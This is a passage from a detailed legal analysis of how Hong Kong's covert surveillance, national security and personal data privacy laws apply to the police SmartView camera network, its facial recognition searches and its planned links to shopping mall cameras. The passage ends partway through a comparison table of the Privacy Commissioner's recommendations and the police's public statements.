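Although these amendments do not regulate SmartView, they show how quickly the rules around it can change. The Chief Executive made them with the committee, and they took effect on the day of publication, without a vote in the legislature. The government then briefed lawmakers in a paper to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). Cheng reported in *Withholding device passwords punishable under tightened national security rules* that the government gave the "complex and volatile geopolitical situation" as a reason for vigilance. The government might be able to make special rules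 for camera searches in national security cases in the same way, if they fell within one of the seven measures.

### Why the covert surveillance law may not reach a street camera

The Interception of Communications and Surveillance Ordinance (Cap. 589) regulates covert surveillance by the police and other agencies in Hong Kong. According to the Hong Kong Yearbook, it took effect in August 2006 and created an independent commissioner to oversee the agencies that use such methods. A judge on a special panel must approve the interception of communications and the more intrusive kinds of covert surveillance, while a senior officer can approve the less intrusive kinds. If SmartView face searches came under this statute, they would have a much firmer legal framework than the police's internal rules provide.

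They probably don't. The statute covers surveillance with a device for a specific investigation or operation, and it treats such surveillance as covert only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The person under surveillance has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances.
2. The officers carry it out in a way calculated to keep the person unaware that surveillance is or may be taking place.
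3. It is likely to obtain private information about the person.

A camera on a public street normally fails the first condition, because the statute provides that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy, for its purposes, in what they do in a public place. It makes an exception for what they say, write or read there, so a camera that could capture the text of a letter someone is reading would raise a harder question than one that records people walking past.

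An openly signposted camera is also unlikely to meet the second condition. The standard notice near the police's own cameras says that CCTV is in operation, so a person who has seen it can hardly be unaware that surveillance may be taking place. However, the notice pictured in the original leaflet does not mention facial recognition, and somebody who knows about a camera may not know that software is searching for their face. A lawyer could argue that a live search for one suspect is covert in this sense even though the camera is not.

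The argument is stronger for some third-party cameras. Tang told lawmakers in February that notices would appear in every area with cameras, but according to the police's SmartView page, property owners decide whether to put up notices near connected third-party cameras. If an owner doesn't put one up, people might see the camera without knowing it is connected to the police.

Even so, a challenger would also have to overcome the rule about public places. British law has no such blanket exclusion for activity in public. British guidance treats ordinary public CCTV as overt, but tells the police to consider a surveillance authorisation if they plan to use it covertly to follow a particular person. Hong Kong's legislators wrote their exclusion in 2006, when a street camera could record a face but the police could not realistically search thousands of cameras for it.

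In national security cases, different covert surveillance rules apply. The Chief Executive takes the place of the panel judge, and the national security committee, instead of the independent commissioner, supervises the police. The Chief Executive may appoint an independent person to help the committee. The Secretary for Security also issued operating principles that officers must follow, according to the Hong Kong Security Bureau (2020). But these rules define covert surveillance in much the same way as Cap. 589, so an open camera on a public street would normally fall outside them too, and the police would not need the Chief Executive's approval to search its footage.

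### The general police power

No statute deals specifically with public cameras, so the police have to rely on their general duties. Section 10 of the Police Force Ordinance (Cap. 232) requires the force to take lawful measures to preserve the peace, prevent and detect crime, and prevent injury to life and property. John Lee, then Secretary for Security and now Chief Executive, referred to the duty to prevent and detect crime in the Hong Kong government's *Images or videos captured by CCTV systems*, a written reply to lawmakers in March 2020.

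The duty is a sensible basis for putting up cameras. No law forbids the police to look at a public street, and watching it through a camera is not obviously different. But section 10 refers to *lawful* measures, so it cannot by itself make a measure lawful. If a face search breached the privacy ordinance or the constitutional right to privacy, the police could not justify it by citing their duty to detect crime.

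A general duty also does not list which offences are serious enough for a search, limit how long a live search may run or require figures to be published, as a specific law on facial recognition might. After Tang's remarks in October 2025, Eric Lai, a senior fellow at the Georgetown Center for Asian Law, told AFP that Hong Kong's police had no effective independent oversight and that the city lacked clear rules on AI in law enforcement, as Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras* reported. The police have since described their internal rules in more detail, but the legislature has not passed a specific law on police facial recognition.

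### The committee that courts cannot review

The Committee for Safeguarding National Security makes policy and coordinates major operations. The Chief Executive chairs it, and its members include the police commissioner and the head of the force's national security department. Beijing appoints an adviser who sits in on its meetings. Under Article 14, nobody may interfere with its work, its information is not open to disclosure, and its decisions are not "amenable to judicial review", meaning courts cannot rule on whether they are lawful.

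In 2023 the publisher Jimmy Lai challenged the committee's advice to refuse a work visa to the British barrister he had chosen for a national security trial. The High Court held that, because of the bar, it had no power to review the committee's actions.

No published document places SmartView under this committee. The committees on district governance oversee the programme, and police officers decide on individual searches. Article 14 does not protect those decisions merely because an officer mentions national security. A person could still ask a court to review an ordinary police decision to run a face search, including on constitutional grounds.

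If the committee itself decided how the police should use SmartView in national security work, a court could not review that decision, and the public would have no right to learn of it. The police could then argue that a challenge to their search was really a challenge to the committee's decision. A court might not agree, since the officers who carried out the search would still have to act within the law. Article 47 could also hinder a challenge. When a court has to decide whether an act involves national security or whether evidence involves state secrets, it must obtain a binding certificate from the Chief Executive.

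### Beijing's office and the footage

The Office for Safeguarding National Security is a separate body that belongs to the central government in Beijing, which funds it. Mainland security authorities send its staff. Under Article 49, it collects and analyses intelligence, guides Hong Kong's national security work, and handles certain cases itself.

Article 50 requires the office's staff to obey both Hong Kong and national law, and forbids the office from infringing people's lawful rights. But under Article 60, Hong Kong has no jurisdiction over acts that the office and its staff perform in the course of duty in accordance with the National Security Law. Hong Kong officers may not search or detain anyone on duty who carries the office's identity document, or inspect their vehicle. National authorities supervise the staff instead. So if the office received SmartView data and used it in such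 acts, a Hong Kong resident could not expect a local court or the Privacy Commissioner to examine what it did.

Several provisions could lead to such a transfer:

- Article 53 requires the office's departments to set up ways of working with the relevant Hong Kong authorities "to enhance information sharing and operations coordination".
- Article 61 requires Hong Kong government departments to give the office the facilities and support it needs for its work.
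- Article 55 lets the office take over a case in exceptional situations, such as a major and imminent threat, if the central government approves. Mainland criminal procedure then applies, and people and organisations in Hong Kong must comply with the office's lawful measures.

The regulations of May 2025 set out the general duty of support in more detailed local law. They require public servants to give the office necessary and reasonable assistance when it asks, and they create offences such as disobeying its legal documents or revealing its investigations.

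None of these provisions mentions cameras or requires a permanent feed from SmartView. Article 61 refers to "necessary" support for work done under the law, so it does not cover everything the office might want. But the texts do not list the kinds of information they cover, and handing over footage of a suspect would easily count as "information sharing". The National Security Law does not require a Hong Kong court to approve a transfer, and the person concerned would probably never find out about it. The police would still be subject to Hong Kong law when handing data over, although the privacy ordinance has exemptions for security and crime.

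The police can therefore legally share SmartView data with the office, and in some cases they may have to, but this does not show that they have done so. In June 2025 the national security police and the office announced their first publicly known joint operation, an investigation into suspected collusion. The operation showed that the two bodies cooperate, but they did not mention SmartView or facial recognition.

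Some press reports have described a direct link between Hong Kong's cameras and Sharp Eyes, a programme that joins up public cameras across mainland China. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police are integrating CCTV with Beijing’s Sharp Eyes project*, for example, reported that the police were connecting railway cameras to the programme. This looks like a translation error. SmartView's official Chinese name, as in the Chinese text of the February 2026 paper, is 銳眼, literally "sharp eyes". The mainland programme has a different Chinese name, 雪亮工程.

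The report credited Sharp Eyes with helping to detect 292 criminal cases in Hong Kong by April 2025. Two months later, Tang gave a figure of over 300 for the police's own camera system, which also suggests that both numbers describe SmartView. The report is good evidence that the police were connecting railway cameras to their own network, but it contains no evidence that they were sending the pictures to the mainland.

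## How the privacy ordinance applies to a police face search

According to Zhao, the police say their limits of 31 days for footage and 180 days for facial recognition data are "in accordance with the city's privacy laws". The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (Cap. 486), Hong Kong's general data protection law, specifies neither limit. It sets six broad principles and exempts some police work from two of them. Whether the police comply therefore depends on what they collect, why they need it and how long they need it.

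### Who and what the ordinance covers

The ordinance applies to the police. Section 3 of the Hong Kong Government's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (2022) provides that it "binds the Government", and other sections mention the force by name. One of these sets a special rule for how the police must answer people who ask about their criminal record, which would be unnecessary if the ordinance did not cover the police.

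Personal data must meet three conditions:

1. It relates directly or indirectly to a living individual.
2. It is reasonably practicable to work out that individual's identity from it, directly or indirectly.
3. It is in a form that somebody can practicably access or process.

A clear recording of a face can meet all three. So can a facial template if the police could identify the person, for example by comparing the template with a named photograph.

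The ordinance has no special rule for biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. European Union law puts such data in a special category with stricter conditions, but Hong Kong applies the same principles to a facial template as to a phone number. Sensitivity still matters indirectly, because the security principle requires data users to consider the kind of data they hold and the harm a leak could do.

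The 2022 text appears to be current on these points. Linklaters' *Data Protected Hong Kong*, a legal guide last updated in June 2026, dates the significant amendments to 2012 and 2021. Walsh (2026), in *Looking back, looking forward*, described legislative reform in 2025 as "limited". There may have been smaller amendments, but neither guide reports a change in the principles or the police exemptions since 2024.

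### The six principles

The principles apply to "data users", meaning anyone who controls the collection, holding, processing or use of personal data. For a SmartView face search, that includes the police. In summary, the data protection principles require the following:

1. Collection: a data user may collect personal data only for a lawful purpose directly related to its work. The data must be adequate but not excessive, and the means must be lawful and fair. People must normally learn the purpose of the collection and who might receive the data.
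2. Accuracy and retention: the data user must take all practicable steps to keep the data accurate and to avoid keeping it longer than necessary for its purpose.
3. Use: the data user may not use the data for a new purpose without the person's express and voluntary consent. A purpose directly related to the original one does not count as new.
4. Security: the data user must take all practicable steps to protect the data against unauthorised or accidental access, loss or use.
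5. Openness: people must be able to find out the data user's policies and practices, the kinds of personal data it holds and the main purposes.
6. Access and correction: people may ask whether a data user holds data about them, see it and have mistakes corrected.

The first principle requires collection to be "necessary for or directly related to" its purpose, so the police do not have to prove that they could not have solved a case without collecting the data. The separate rule against excessive collection limits a face search more.

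### Eastweek and the anonymous passer-by

In September 1997 a photographer for the Hong Kong magazine Eastweek used a long lens to photograph a woman in a crowded street in Causeway Bay. The magazine printed the picture in an article on street fashion, called her "Japanese Mushroom Head" and mocked her handbag. After her colleagues teased her, she complained to the Privacy Commissioner, who found that the magazine had collected her personal data unfairly.

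In *Eastweek Publisher Limited v Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data* (2000), the Hong Kong Court of Appeal overturned that finding by two to one. Justice Ribeiro, who gave the main judgment, held that collecting personal data means compiling information about someone whom the data user has identified or "intends or seeks to identify". The magazine neither knew nor cared who the woman was. Ribeiro reasoned that if she had asked a year later what it held about her, the staff would have said they had no records on her, even though the picture was still in the archive.

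Justice Wong dissented, arguing that a photograph shows one particular person and that somebody may well recognise that person in a place as small as Hong Kong. Justice Godfrey called this a "powerful argument" but sided with Ribeiro.

Later courts have followed the majority's approach. A law book by the Privacy Commissioner's office (PCPD) describes a dispute over the minutes of a meeting about boiler repairs. The court held that the minutes did not contain the complainant's personal data, partly because the complainant's identity was not important to whoever kept them.

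SmartView's street cameras film huge numbers of people whose names the police neither know nor want. Under *Eastweek*, recording them may not count as collecting their personal data. But the police have a weaker case than the magazine did, since they record streets partly to identify some of the people later. Ribeiro also gave police databases of wanted persons' photographs as a clear example of personal data. These photographs count even when the police do not yet know a wanted person's name, because they want to find it out.

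### Whether a facial template changes the answer

In a face search, the police clearly collect personal data about the person they are looking for, but it is less clear whether they also collect it about everyone else in the footage.

The police could argue that the privacy ordinance does not apply when a search finds no match for a passer-by's face. The software only turns the face into numbers and compares them, and no officer looks at the result. On this view, the police are as indifferent to the passer-by's identity as Eastweek was to that of the woman it photographed in Causeway Bay.

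The opposing argument is that the software can only find the suspect by checking every face, so the search is an identity check on everyone in the footage. The then Privacy Commissioner came close to this view in Hong Kong Lawyer's *Facial Recognition and CCTV surveillance* (2019), which said that using CCTV footage to identify people by automated means "would amount to collection of personal data". However, the article did not discuss people whom the software immediately rules out, and the Commissioner's opinion does not bind a court.

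The answer should depend largely on what happens to the template after the comparison. If the software deletes it within a second, *Eastweek* gives the police a respectable defence. If they keep it for 180 days, the defence is much weaker, because the obvious reason to keep it is to find that person later. The police could search stored templates for a face, which Eastweek's staff could not do with their archive.

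A false match also changes how the ordinance applies. When the software flags a passer-by, an officer examines the picture to decide whether it shows the suspect. The police are then trying to identify the passer-by, even if only for a minute.

Hong Kong's courts do not appear to have ruled on these questions. If the police did rely on *Eastweek*, their claim to follow the privacy laws might be correct for most passers-by, but only because the collection rules did not apply to them, which would be an odd basis for telling the public that their data is protected.

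The Hong Kong Court of Appeal also held that the ordinance protects only privacy in personal information, which it distinguished from freedom from surveillance. Police could therefore comply fully with the ordinance without addressing a person's objection to being watched.

### What the crime and security exemptions lift

Police work would be difficult if suspects could demand to see their files, so the ordinance has exemptions for crime and security, though they are narrower than they sound.

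| | Crime (section 58) | Security (section 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purposes covered | Preventing or detecting crime; catching, prosecuting or detaining offenders | Safeguarding security, defence or international relations "in respect of Hong Kong" |
| Principles it can lift | 3 (use) and 6 (access) | 3 (use) and 6 (access) |
| What must be shown | Applying the principle would be likely to prejudice one of these purposes | The same |
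| Certificate | None | The Chief Executive or Chief Secretary may sign one |
| Can the government stop an investigation by the Privacy Commissioner? | Not under this section | Yes, by a direction in the certificate |

PCPD's *Table 1*, a summary of the exemptions, likewise lists only principles 3 and 6 for both sections. The rules on collection, accuracy, retention, security and openness therefore stay in force, even in a murder or terrorism case. However, under its own exception, the first principle does not require informing people when doing so would be likely to prejudice the investigation.

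The test of prejudice applies to particular data and a particular use, so the police do not meet it merely by holding the data and investigating crime. But a person accused of using data for a new purpose has a defence if they had reasonable grounds to believe that following the principle would have been likely to cause prejudice.

Searches for missing people may need another exemption, because a person who wanders away from a care home has not committed a crime. Section 63C lifts the duty to inform and the limit on new uses when they would be likely to hinder a rescue or the identification of someone in a life-threatening situation. A search for a confused 85-year-old on a cold night should qualify.

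The security exemption is much stronger than the crime exemption because a certificate can support it. The certificate can be evidence that an exemption from the right of access was needed, or that somebody used the data for security purposes. Because it is only "evidence", a court could weigh other evidence against it, whereas a certificate under Article 47 of the National Security Law binds the court.

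The Chief Executive or Chief Secretary can also use a certificate to direct the Privacy Commissioner not to inspect or investigate, and the Commissioner must obey. The certificate must relate to particular personal data and give reasons for the direction, but section 57 does not require it to be published or limit how much data one certificate can cover.

The direction under section 57 can also cover principles other than the two that the section lifts. For example, the rule on retention would still apply to templates in a security case, but the Chief Executive could stop the Commissioner from investigating whether the police had kept them for too long. No such certificate for SmartView has become public.

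A third exemption, section 58A, removes material obtained under the covert surveillance statute, Cap. 589, from the privacy ordinance altogether. It probably doesn't help the police here, because a face search on an open street camera is unlikely to count as covert surveillance. If face searches were brought under Cap. 589, the police would need authorisation under that statute, but because of section 58A the privacy ordinance would no longer protect the resulting data.

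### A burglary search, principle by principle

Suppose a burglar breaks into a shop in Sham Shui Po at 2 a.m. The shop's camera records a usable picture of the burglar, and an inspector approves a search of four hours of footage from six SmartView cameras nearby. The software processes 900 faces and finds the suspect twice. It finds no match for a nurse walking home from a late shift. Assume, despite *Eastweek*, that the police have collected personal data about both the suspect and the nurse.

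Under the first principle, detecting burglary is a lawful police purpose, and four hours of footage from six cameras is a modest search. The police had to run the nurse's face through the software to rule it out, so that step is probably not excessive either. Keeping the nurse's template afterwards is much harder to justify.

The police should also inform people of the purpose where practicable. They need not warn the suspect about this search, but a sign saying that the cameras may use facial recognition would hardly harm the investigation, since Chow had already announced this publicly. The police might argue that a general notice about crime prevention is enough, because the ordinance lets a data user describe the purpose in general terms.

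The second principle requires the police to take practicable steps to ensure that the data is accurate. If an officer has reasonable grounds to think that a match is wrong, the police must stop using it for its intended purpose or erase it. The police need the suspect's clips as evidence, so they can keep them until the case and any appeal are over. They have no comparable need for the nurse's data once the search is finished.

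The third principle causes no difficulty while the police use the footage to investigate the burglary. If they later search the same templates for a fraud suspect, whether that counts as a new use depends on how they defined the original purpose. It would be a new use if the purpose was "investigating this burglary", but not if it was "detecting crime". Even for a new use, the police could rely on section 58 by showing that asking for consent would be likely to prejudice the fraud case, which it usually would.

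The fourth principle protects the suspect and the nurse equally. The approval rule, the logs and the dedicated network are all relevant, and if they work as described, the police have a fairly good case. The standard should be high because people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password.

The fifth principle is a bigger problem for the police because neither the crime exemption nor the security exemption covers it. It entitles the nurse to find out what kind of personal data they hold, but the police have not made clear whose facial recognition data they keep for 180 days. The term "facial recognition data" alone probably doesn't satisfy the principle, though a clear answer in the privacy policy statement linked from the Hong Kong Police Force's SmartView page might.

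Under the sixth principle, the police can refuse to show the suspect the file during the investigation, because the suspect could use it to destroy evidence or invent an alibi. They would need a different reason to refuse the nurse.

### The same footage in a national security case

Suppose the force's national security department wants the same four hours because somebody put up posters that it considers seditious. Sedition is a crime, so the police can already rely on section 58, just as they could for the burglary. The principles on collection, retention, security and openness still apply.

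But the "not excessive" requirement is harder to apply in a national security case. In the burglary, the police are only looking for the person who committed it. Here, they might also want to know whom the suspect met that night, who stopped to read the posters and who came back the next day. Each of these could be a lead, so the broader purpose can justify collecting more data about more people.

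Section 57 also covers police work that is not aimed at a particular offence, such as collecting intelligence. The ordinance does not define "security" beyond specifying that it includes keeping out people who have no right to be in Hong Kong. A court would probably accept that the term covers national security, at least where the threat concerns Hong Kong. To be exempt from the limit on new uses, the police would still have to show that applying it would be likely to prejudice security. They may not need the exemption for footage from their own cameras, because national security is now one of SmartView's stated purposes.

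Section 60B also makes the footage easier to share. It lifts the limit on new uses when an enactment or rule of law requires or authorises them, with no need to prove prejudice. The May 2025 regulations on assisting Beijing's security office could well count as such an enactment.

Section 33 would restrict transfers of personal data out of Hong Kong, but the 2022 text marks it "Not yet in operation". Even if it came into force, it would allow transfers of data exempt from the third principle.

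The largest change is that the Chief Executive could sign a certificate to end the Privacy Commissioner's investigation if the nurse complained about the search for the person with the posters. Section 58 would give the government no power to stop an investigation into the burglary search.

### If the passer-by asks for the data

The nurse can ask the police in writing whether they hold the nurse's personal data and request a copy. The police normally have 40 days to comply, and any fee must not be excessive. The police must refuse if they cannot confirm who is asking, and may refuse if the nurse does not give them enough information to find the data.

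The nurse could supply the street and the time, but if the police store templates without names, a search for the nurse's name will find nothing. The police might then say, like the imaginary Eastweek staff, that they hold no record of this person. To give a better answer, they might have to ask for a photograph and run another face search to find the nurse. Someone worried about facial recognition might therefore have to submit to more of it, because there may be no other way to find the right template.

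The time limits are also a problem, because the police have 40 days to answer a request but delete ordinary footage within 31. Section 19 lets a data user take account of any processing, including deletion, that would have happened anyway after the request arrived. The police could therefore seemingly let the footage expire on schedule, even if the nurse asked for it the morning after. A fair procedure would set the clip aside as soon as the request came in. The facial recognition data would probably still exist, but a list of 512 numbers isn't intelligible, and the police would have to provide the data in an intelligible form as far as practicable.

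The clip will also show other people, whose data the police may not disclose without their consent. The police must still provide what they can, which they could do by blurring the other faces.

The police could also rely on section 58. Giving the nurse a clip of their own walk home would rarely harm a burglary investigation, though it might if it revealed which cameras the police had searched before they caught the suspect. If even confirming that the data exists would be likely to cause prejudice, section 63 removes the nurse's right to know whether the police hold it. The police may then reply that they have no personal data whose existence they must disclose, so the nurse cannot tell whether they hold no data or a lot of it.

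The police must record their reasons for a refusal in a log book, which is a small safeguard against overuse of the non-committal reply. When they give that reply, the entry must include the harm that disclosure would have caused. They must keep each entry for at least four years unless regulations set a different period, and the Privacy Commissioner may inspect the log.

### Why 180 days needs its own justification

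The ordinance's second principle requires data users to take all practicable steps to avoid keeping data longer than necessary. Section 26 also requires them to take all practicable steps to erase data they no longer need for the purpose for which it was used, unless another law forbids erasure or keeping the data is in the public interest. The police probably based their own "public interest" exception to the 31-day limit on the one in section 26.

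A fixed limit works differently from both rules. If the police no longer need the nurse's template on the second day, they should erase it that day, and their promise to erase it within 180 days does not permit them to wait. But a court might accept a period longer than 180 days for data about a suspect in an unsolved murder. The six-month maximum is a policy choice, whereas the police's promise to keep data only as long as necessary restates the law.

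A computer can enforce a fixed limit automatically, an auditor can check it, and it prevents an officer from keeping everything just in case. But the police still need to show why the limit is 180 rather than 60 or 90.

The low cost of storage doesn't justify keeping the data, because the test under the ordinance is whether keeping it is necessary. The police's argument about old crimes is relevant, and they could measure how often it applies. Suppose that in the first year 95 of every 100 useful matches came from data less than 60 days old. The police would then have to explain why the remaining five justified keeping everybody's data for another four months. They might succeed if those five matches were in rape and murder cases, but would struggle if they were in theft cases.

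The retention rules also depend on how broadly the police define their purpose. If the purpose is to solve one burglary, the police no longer need the nurse's template once the search ends. If it is to solve any crime that might come to light later, they could need it indefinitely, because anybody might turn out to be a suspect or a witness. The rules would have little effect if a court accepted such a broad purpose without question. The better reading is that "not excessive" in the first principle and "necessary" in the second should together prevent this, but no published decision on SmartView settles the point.

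### Searches for ten or more people

Section 30 of the ordinance, which has received little attention in the debate about SmartView, also restricts automated "matching procedures". These compare personal data about ten or more people with data collected about them for another purpose, where the result could be used against any of them. The data user needs the consent of everyone concerned or of the Privacy Commissioner, unless a notice from the Commissioner or a listed statute already permits the procedure.

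The burglary search involves one suspect, well below the ten people needed for a matching procedure. A live search for fifty wanted people might qualify. The police could answer that it doesn't, because they collected the photographs and the street footage for the same purpose, fighting crime. That argument is decent for photographs of people they have arrested, but weaker for pictures that another department or company collected for its own reasons. The police could also argue that a search qualifies only if at least ten of the wanted people appear in the footage, and the ordinance's wording leaves some room for this.

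The crime and security exemptions do not cover section 30. If section 30 applied, the Commissioner would have 45 days to decide on a request for consent, and would have to consider the public interest, the accuracy of the results and whether there was a practicable alternative. These are sensible things to consider for a live search. The police have not mentioned asking for consent in their reported statements, perhaps because they concluded they did not need it.

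### Penalties and remedies

Breaking one of the six principles is not in itself a crime. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate and serve an enforcement notice ordering the data user to remedy the breach by a set date. Ignoring the notice is an offence, with a maximum penalty of a HK$50,000 fine and two years in prison on a first conviction. The maximum fine rises to HK$100,000 for later convictions, and a continuing offence carries small daily penalties.

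Breaching some other sections, including the duty to erase data and the rule on matching procedures, is itself an offence, but the maximum fine is only HK$10,000. Fines of this size would have little effect on a programme that costs billions, and they would come out of public money anyway. An enforcement notice ordering the police to delete templates would have a far greater effect.

Penalties are much heavier for individuals who leak data. Someone who discloses personal data without the data user's consent, intending to profit, faces a fine of up to HK$1 million and up to five years in prison. The same maximum applies to someone who discloses data without the subject's consent, intending harm or being reckless about it, and causes harm. An officer who sold pictures of a celebrity from SmartView would therefore risk a far heavier sentence than anyone would for keeping templates too long,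 however many were kept.

People who suffer damage because of a breach can sue for compensation in the District Court, and damage includes injury to feelings. The Commissioner may help them with advice or a lawyer. The police would have a defence if they had taken reasonable care. This remedy would suit someone the police had stopped because of a careless false match. It is much less useful to the nurse, who would have to discover that the police had kept a template and then show that this had caused harm.

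A complainant can normally appeal if the Commissioner investigates but decides not to serve an enforcement notice. Section 49 removes that right if the Commissioner finds that an exemption made the conduct lawful and that a full explanation would be likely to prejudice the interest the exemption protects. The Commissioner then tells the complainant only that there was no breach, and cannot publish a report on the investigation.

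### Reform pending in 2026

The government has been considering stronger privacy rules since at least January 2020, when its consultation paper proposed mandatory reporting of data breaches, among other changes, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Hong Kong, SAR*. The amendment that took effect in October 2021 instead dealt with doxxing, or publishing someone's personal details to harm them.

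In February 2024 the Privacy Commissioner told lawmakers that the government planned to introduce breach reporting, compulsory retention policies for companies and administrative fines, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial. In November, DLA Piper's *Hong Kong updates to the Personal Data Privacy Ordinance put on hold* (2024) reported that the plans had stalled because of concern about the cost to small businesses.

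The Commissioner, Ada Chung, has since revived part of the plan. Kong reported in *Hong Kong plans to revive privacy law* that her office intended to consult lawmakers in 2026 on compulsory breach reporting and related penalties, possibly in phases. By early December the government had put forward 18 measures against data leaks, including free security scans for 3,000 organisations. 陳 (2026) reported in *吳傑莊倡強制通報資料外洩限72小時* that the lawmaker Johnny Ng (吳傑莊) wanted a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches and penalties based on the seriousness of the case.

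The ordinance does not require the police to tell anyone if hackers steal facial templates. Breach reporting would be an improvement for people whom SmartView records, if it covered government departments. But the reported proposals concern leaks and how organisations secure their data. They do not include a special category for biometric data, a limit on police face searches or a change to the certificates under section 57.

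## The Privacy Commissioner and the link to shopping mall cameras

The Privacy Commissioner is the main outside check on how the police handle personal data. The police say the Commissioner has found no legal problem with one part of SmartView, the plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. Under the privacy ordinance, the Chief Executive appoints the Commissioner but needs the legislature's approval to end the appointment early, so the office has some independence from the government it regulates.

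### Four malls and what officers will see

On 18 October 2026 Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, said that talks with private malls had reached their final stage and that the police would start with busy ones. 周砚之 (2026) reported the remarks in *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别*, an article for the mainland news site Guancha. By the police briefing on 5 November, four malls had reportedly agreed. The police do not appear to have named them publicly, but HK01 did so from unnamed sources and RTHK gave the same names, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* and 森焱:

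- Olympian City and Tuen Mun Town Plaza, which belong to the property company Sino Group
- Kwai Chung Shopping Centre, which belongs to the Hong Kong Housing Authority
- Sierra Life in Fanling, which belongs to the Hong Kong Housing Society

Public housing bodies therefore own two of the four, so the list is weaker evidence of enthusiasm among private companies than it first appears. Chow said in February that joining is voluntary, according to The Standard. The police told Sing Tao Headline that malls had responded very positively. When The Collective HK asked the owners of 16 malls about the plan on 20 October, two groups said they had no further information and several did not reply. Sino Group was among the latter, so not replying did not mean that an owner had refused to join.

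Once a mall is connected, officers will be able to view its footage from their offices instead of going there and completing paperwork.

It is less clear whether the link will be continuous. Tang said the police might need a live connection at crime black spots, and that whether it ran 24 hours a day would depend on the circumstances. Facial recognition can also run on these feeds, within the superintendent's limit to crime and high-risk missing people. However, *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* found this explanation in only one report, by ID Tech.

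The police said in November that they might connect the first malls by the end of the year. On 15 November, 香港文匯報 reported that four malls had agreed, but did not report that any had been connected. It seems that no completed connection has been announced since.

Face searches may well work better in malls than on streets, because the light is steadier and people often pass close to the camera. Malls are also hard to avoid in Hong Kong, where many, including Olympian City, connect to railway stations. The Hong Kong Police Force says cameras installed under the scheme capture only public places. It has not made clear whether the same limit applies to malls' own cameras, which might also cover staff areas or clinic entrances.

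### Whether a mall can agree in advance

The Privacy Commissioner's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* (2025) covers ordinary police requests for footage. If the police ask a building manager for recordings, the manager may consider using the crime exemption to hand them over without the consent of the people filmed.

For a particular theft, a mall can judge whether withholding footage would be likely to prejudice the investigation. Making that judgement in advance for every hour of footage from every camera would be much harder, since most of it will show only people shopping.

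Malls have another, probably better, argument. They installed their cameras for security, and helping the police catch thieves is at least directly related to that purpose, so they may not need an exemption. This argument works well for a theft inside the mall, less well when the police are looking for someone suspected of fraud elsewhere, and even less well for a national security investigation unrelated to the mall.

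The answer could also depend on how the link is designed. If footage stays on the mall's system until an officer opens it, each viewing could count as a separate disclosure with its own reason. If the mall streams everything to the police continuously, it discloses all its visitors' images whether or not anyone has committed a crime. The police have not published enough about the design to show which of these applies.

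### What shoppers will be told

In October Tang said the government was still discussing whether to tell people that a mall camera was connected to the police, and that doing so might not be necessary. By June 2026 the Hong Kong Police Force was letting property owners decide whether to post SmartView notices near third-party cameras.

According to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入*, the police explained to Sing Tao Headline that malls already have signs saying that CCTV is in operation. They said that, after consulting the Department of Justice and the Commissioner's office, they had concluded that they did not need to require a SmartView notice under every camera, but would encourage malls to put them up.

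This is a fair answer to a demand for a notice under every camera, but the Commissioner's guidance instead recommends conspicuous notices near the monitored area, and a sign at each entrance might be enough. It also recommends that the notice identify the operator, give a contact for privacy questions and state the specific purpose of the surveillance. An ordinary mall sign would tell shoppers that the mall is recording them, but not that the police can watch the pictures or use them to search for a face.

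The missing information matters because the ordinance normally requires data users to tell people which parties might receive their data. A mall might satisfy the law by mentioning the police in its written privacy policy, but few shoppers read those. A sign at the door seems unlikely to harm an investigation, since Hong Kong media have already named the four malls. It could even help the police, who say that cameras deter crime.

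### What the Commissioner reportedly told the police

According to the broadcaster i-CABLE, a police officer said the Privacy Commissioner saw "absolutely no problem" with the link to shopping mall cameras, either legally or from a regulator's point of view. The quotation is translated in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*.

The police probably did not invent this remark, since the Commissioner could easily have contradicted them. But it is second-hand, and it was about connecting the malls, not face searches in general. The Commissioner could accept that malls may share footage with the police and still have doubts about searching it for faces. The reports also do not establish what the police showed the Commissioner or whether the advice came with conditions.

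*香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* found no statement by the Commissioner on the plan up to 8 November, but it may have missed one because the site could not load the office's press release page. No public statement on face searches in SmartView seems to have appeared since.

The police have referred to the Commissioner throughout the project:

- In February 2024 Raymond Siu, then police chief, said people need not worry about privacy and that officers would consult the Commissioner about facial recognition, RTHK (2024) reported.
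- In 2025 the police said they would seek advice from the Commissioner and the Department of Justice when connecting railway cameras, according to Biometric Update.
- In October 2025, when AFP asked the Commissioner's office whether the police had consulted it on the expansion of the network, it declined to say, Biometric Update reported.

The office did comment in general terms on the original camera plan. *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*, apparently an unofficial copy of a 2024 South China Morning Post article, reports the office's reply that organisations had to collect data lawfully and fairly, and take all practicable steps to notify the people affected. This restates the law and does not show what the office thought of the police's plan.

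Private advice can fix a problem before it harms anyone, but it is a poor substitute for public oversight when only the organisation receiving the advice describes it. It could also make a later complaint awkward, since the Commissioner would have to investigate an arrangement that the office had reportedly approved. Publishing the advice, or a summary of it, would let people see what the office had assessed.

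### The October 2025 guidance

The PCPD's most relevant public position is in its guidance on cameras, which says that facial recognition and tracking "must be supported by strong justification" because the public does not normally expect them. A copy of a 2024 article shows that an earlier edition contained a similar warning, so the police had notice of it long before they switched on facial recognition.

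The guidance is advice and does not bind a court. However, it covers data users generally and does not exclude the police, who say they took an earlier version into account in their policy on notices. The guidance explicitly mentions law enforcement agencies only in a footnote on covert surveillance and in the example about handing over footage.

Privacy Commissioner Ada Chung explained the guidance on two radio programmes the day after its release. According to PCPD's *Reaching Out to the Community* (2025), her office had received 995 enquiries in nine months about installing cameras, the vast majority involving disputes between neighbours. Chung also discussed cameras in vehicles and on drones. The office's account of the interviews does not mention police cameras. The office therefore seems to have written the guidance mainly for other users, although its advice suits a police network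 at least as well.

| What the Commissioner's office recommends | What the police have said publicly |
|---|---|
| Strong justification for facial recognition and tracking | They use it to investigate crime and find high-risk missing people; no minimum seriousness reported for the crime |
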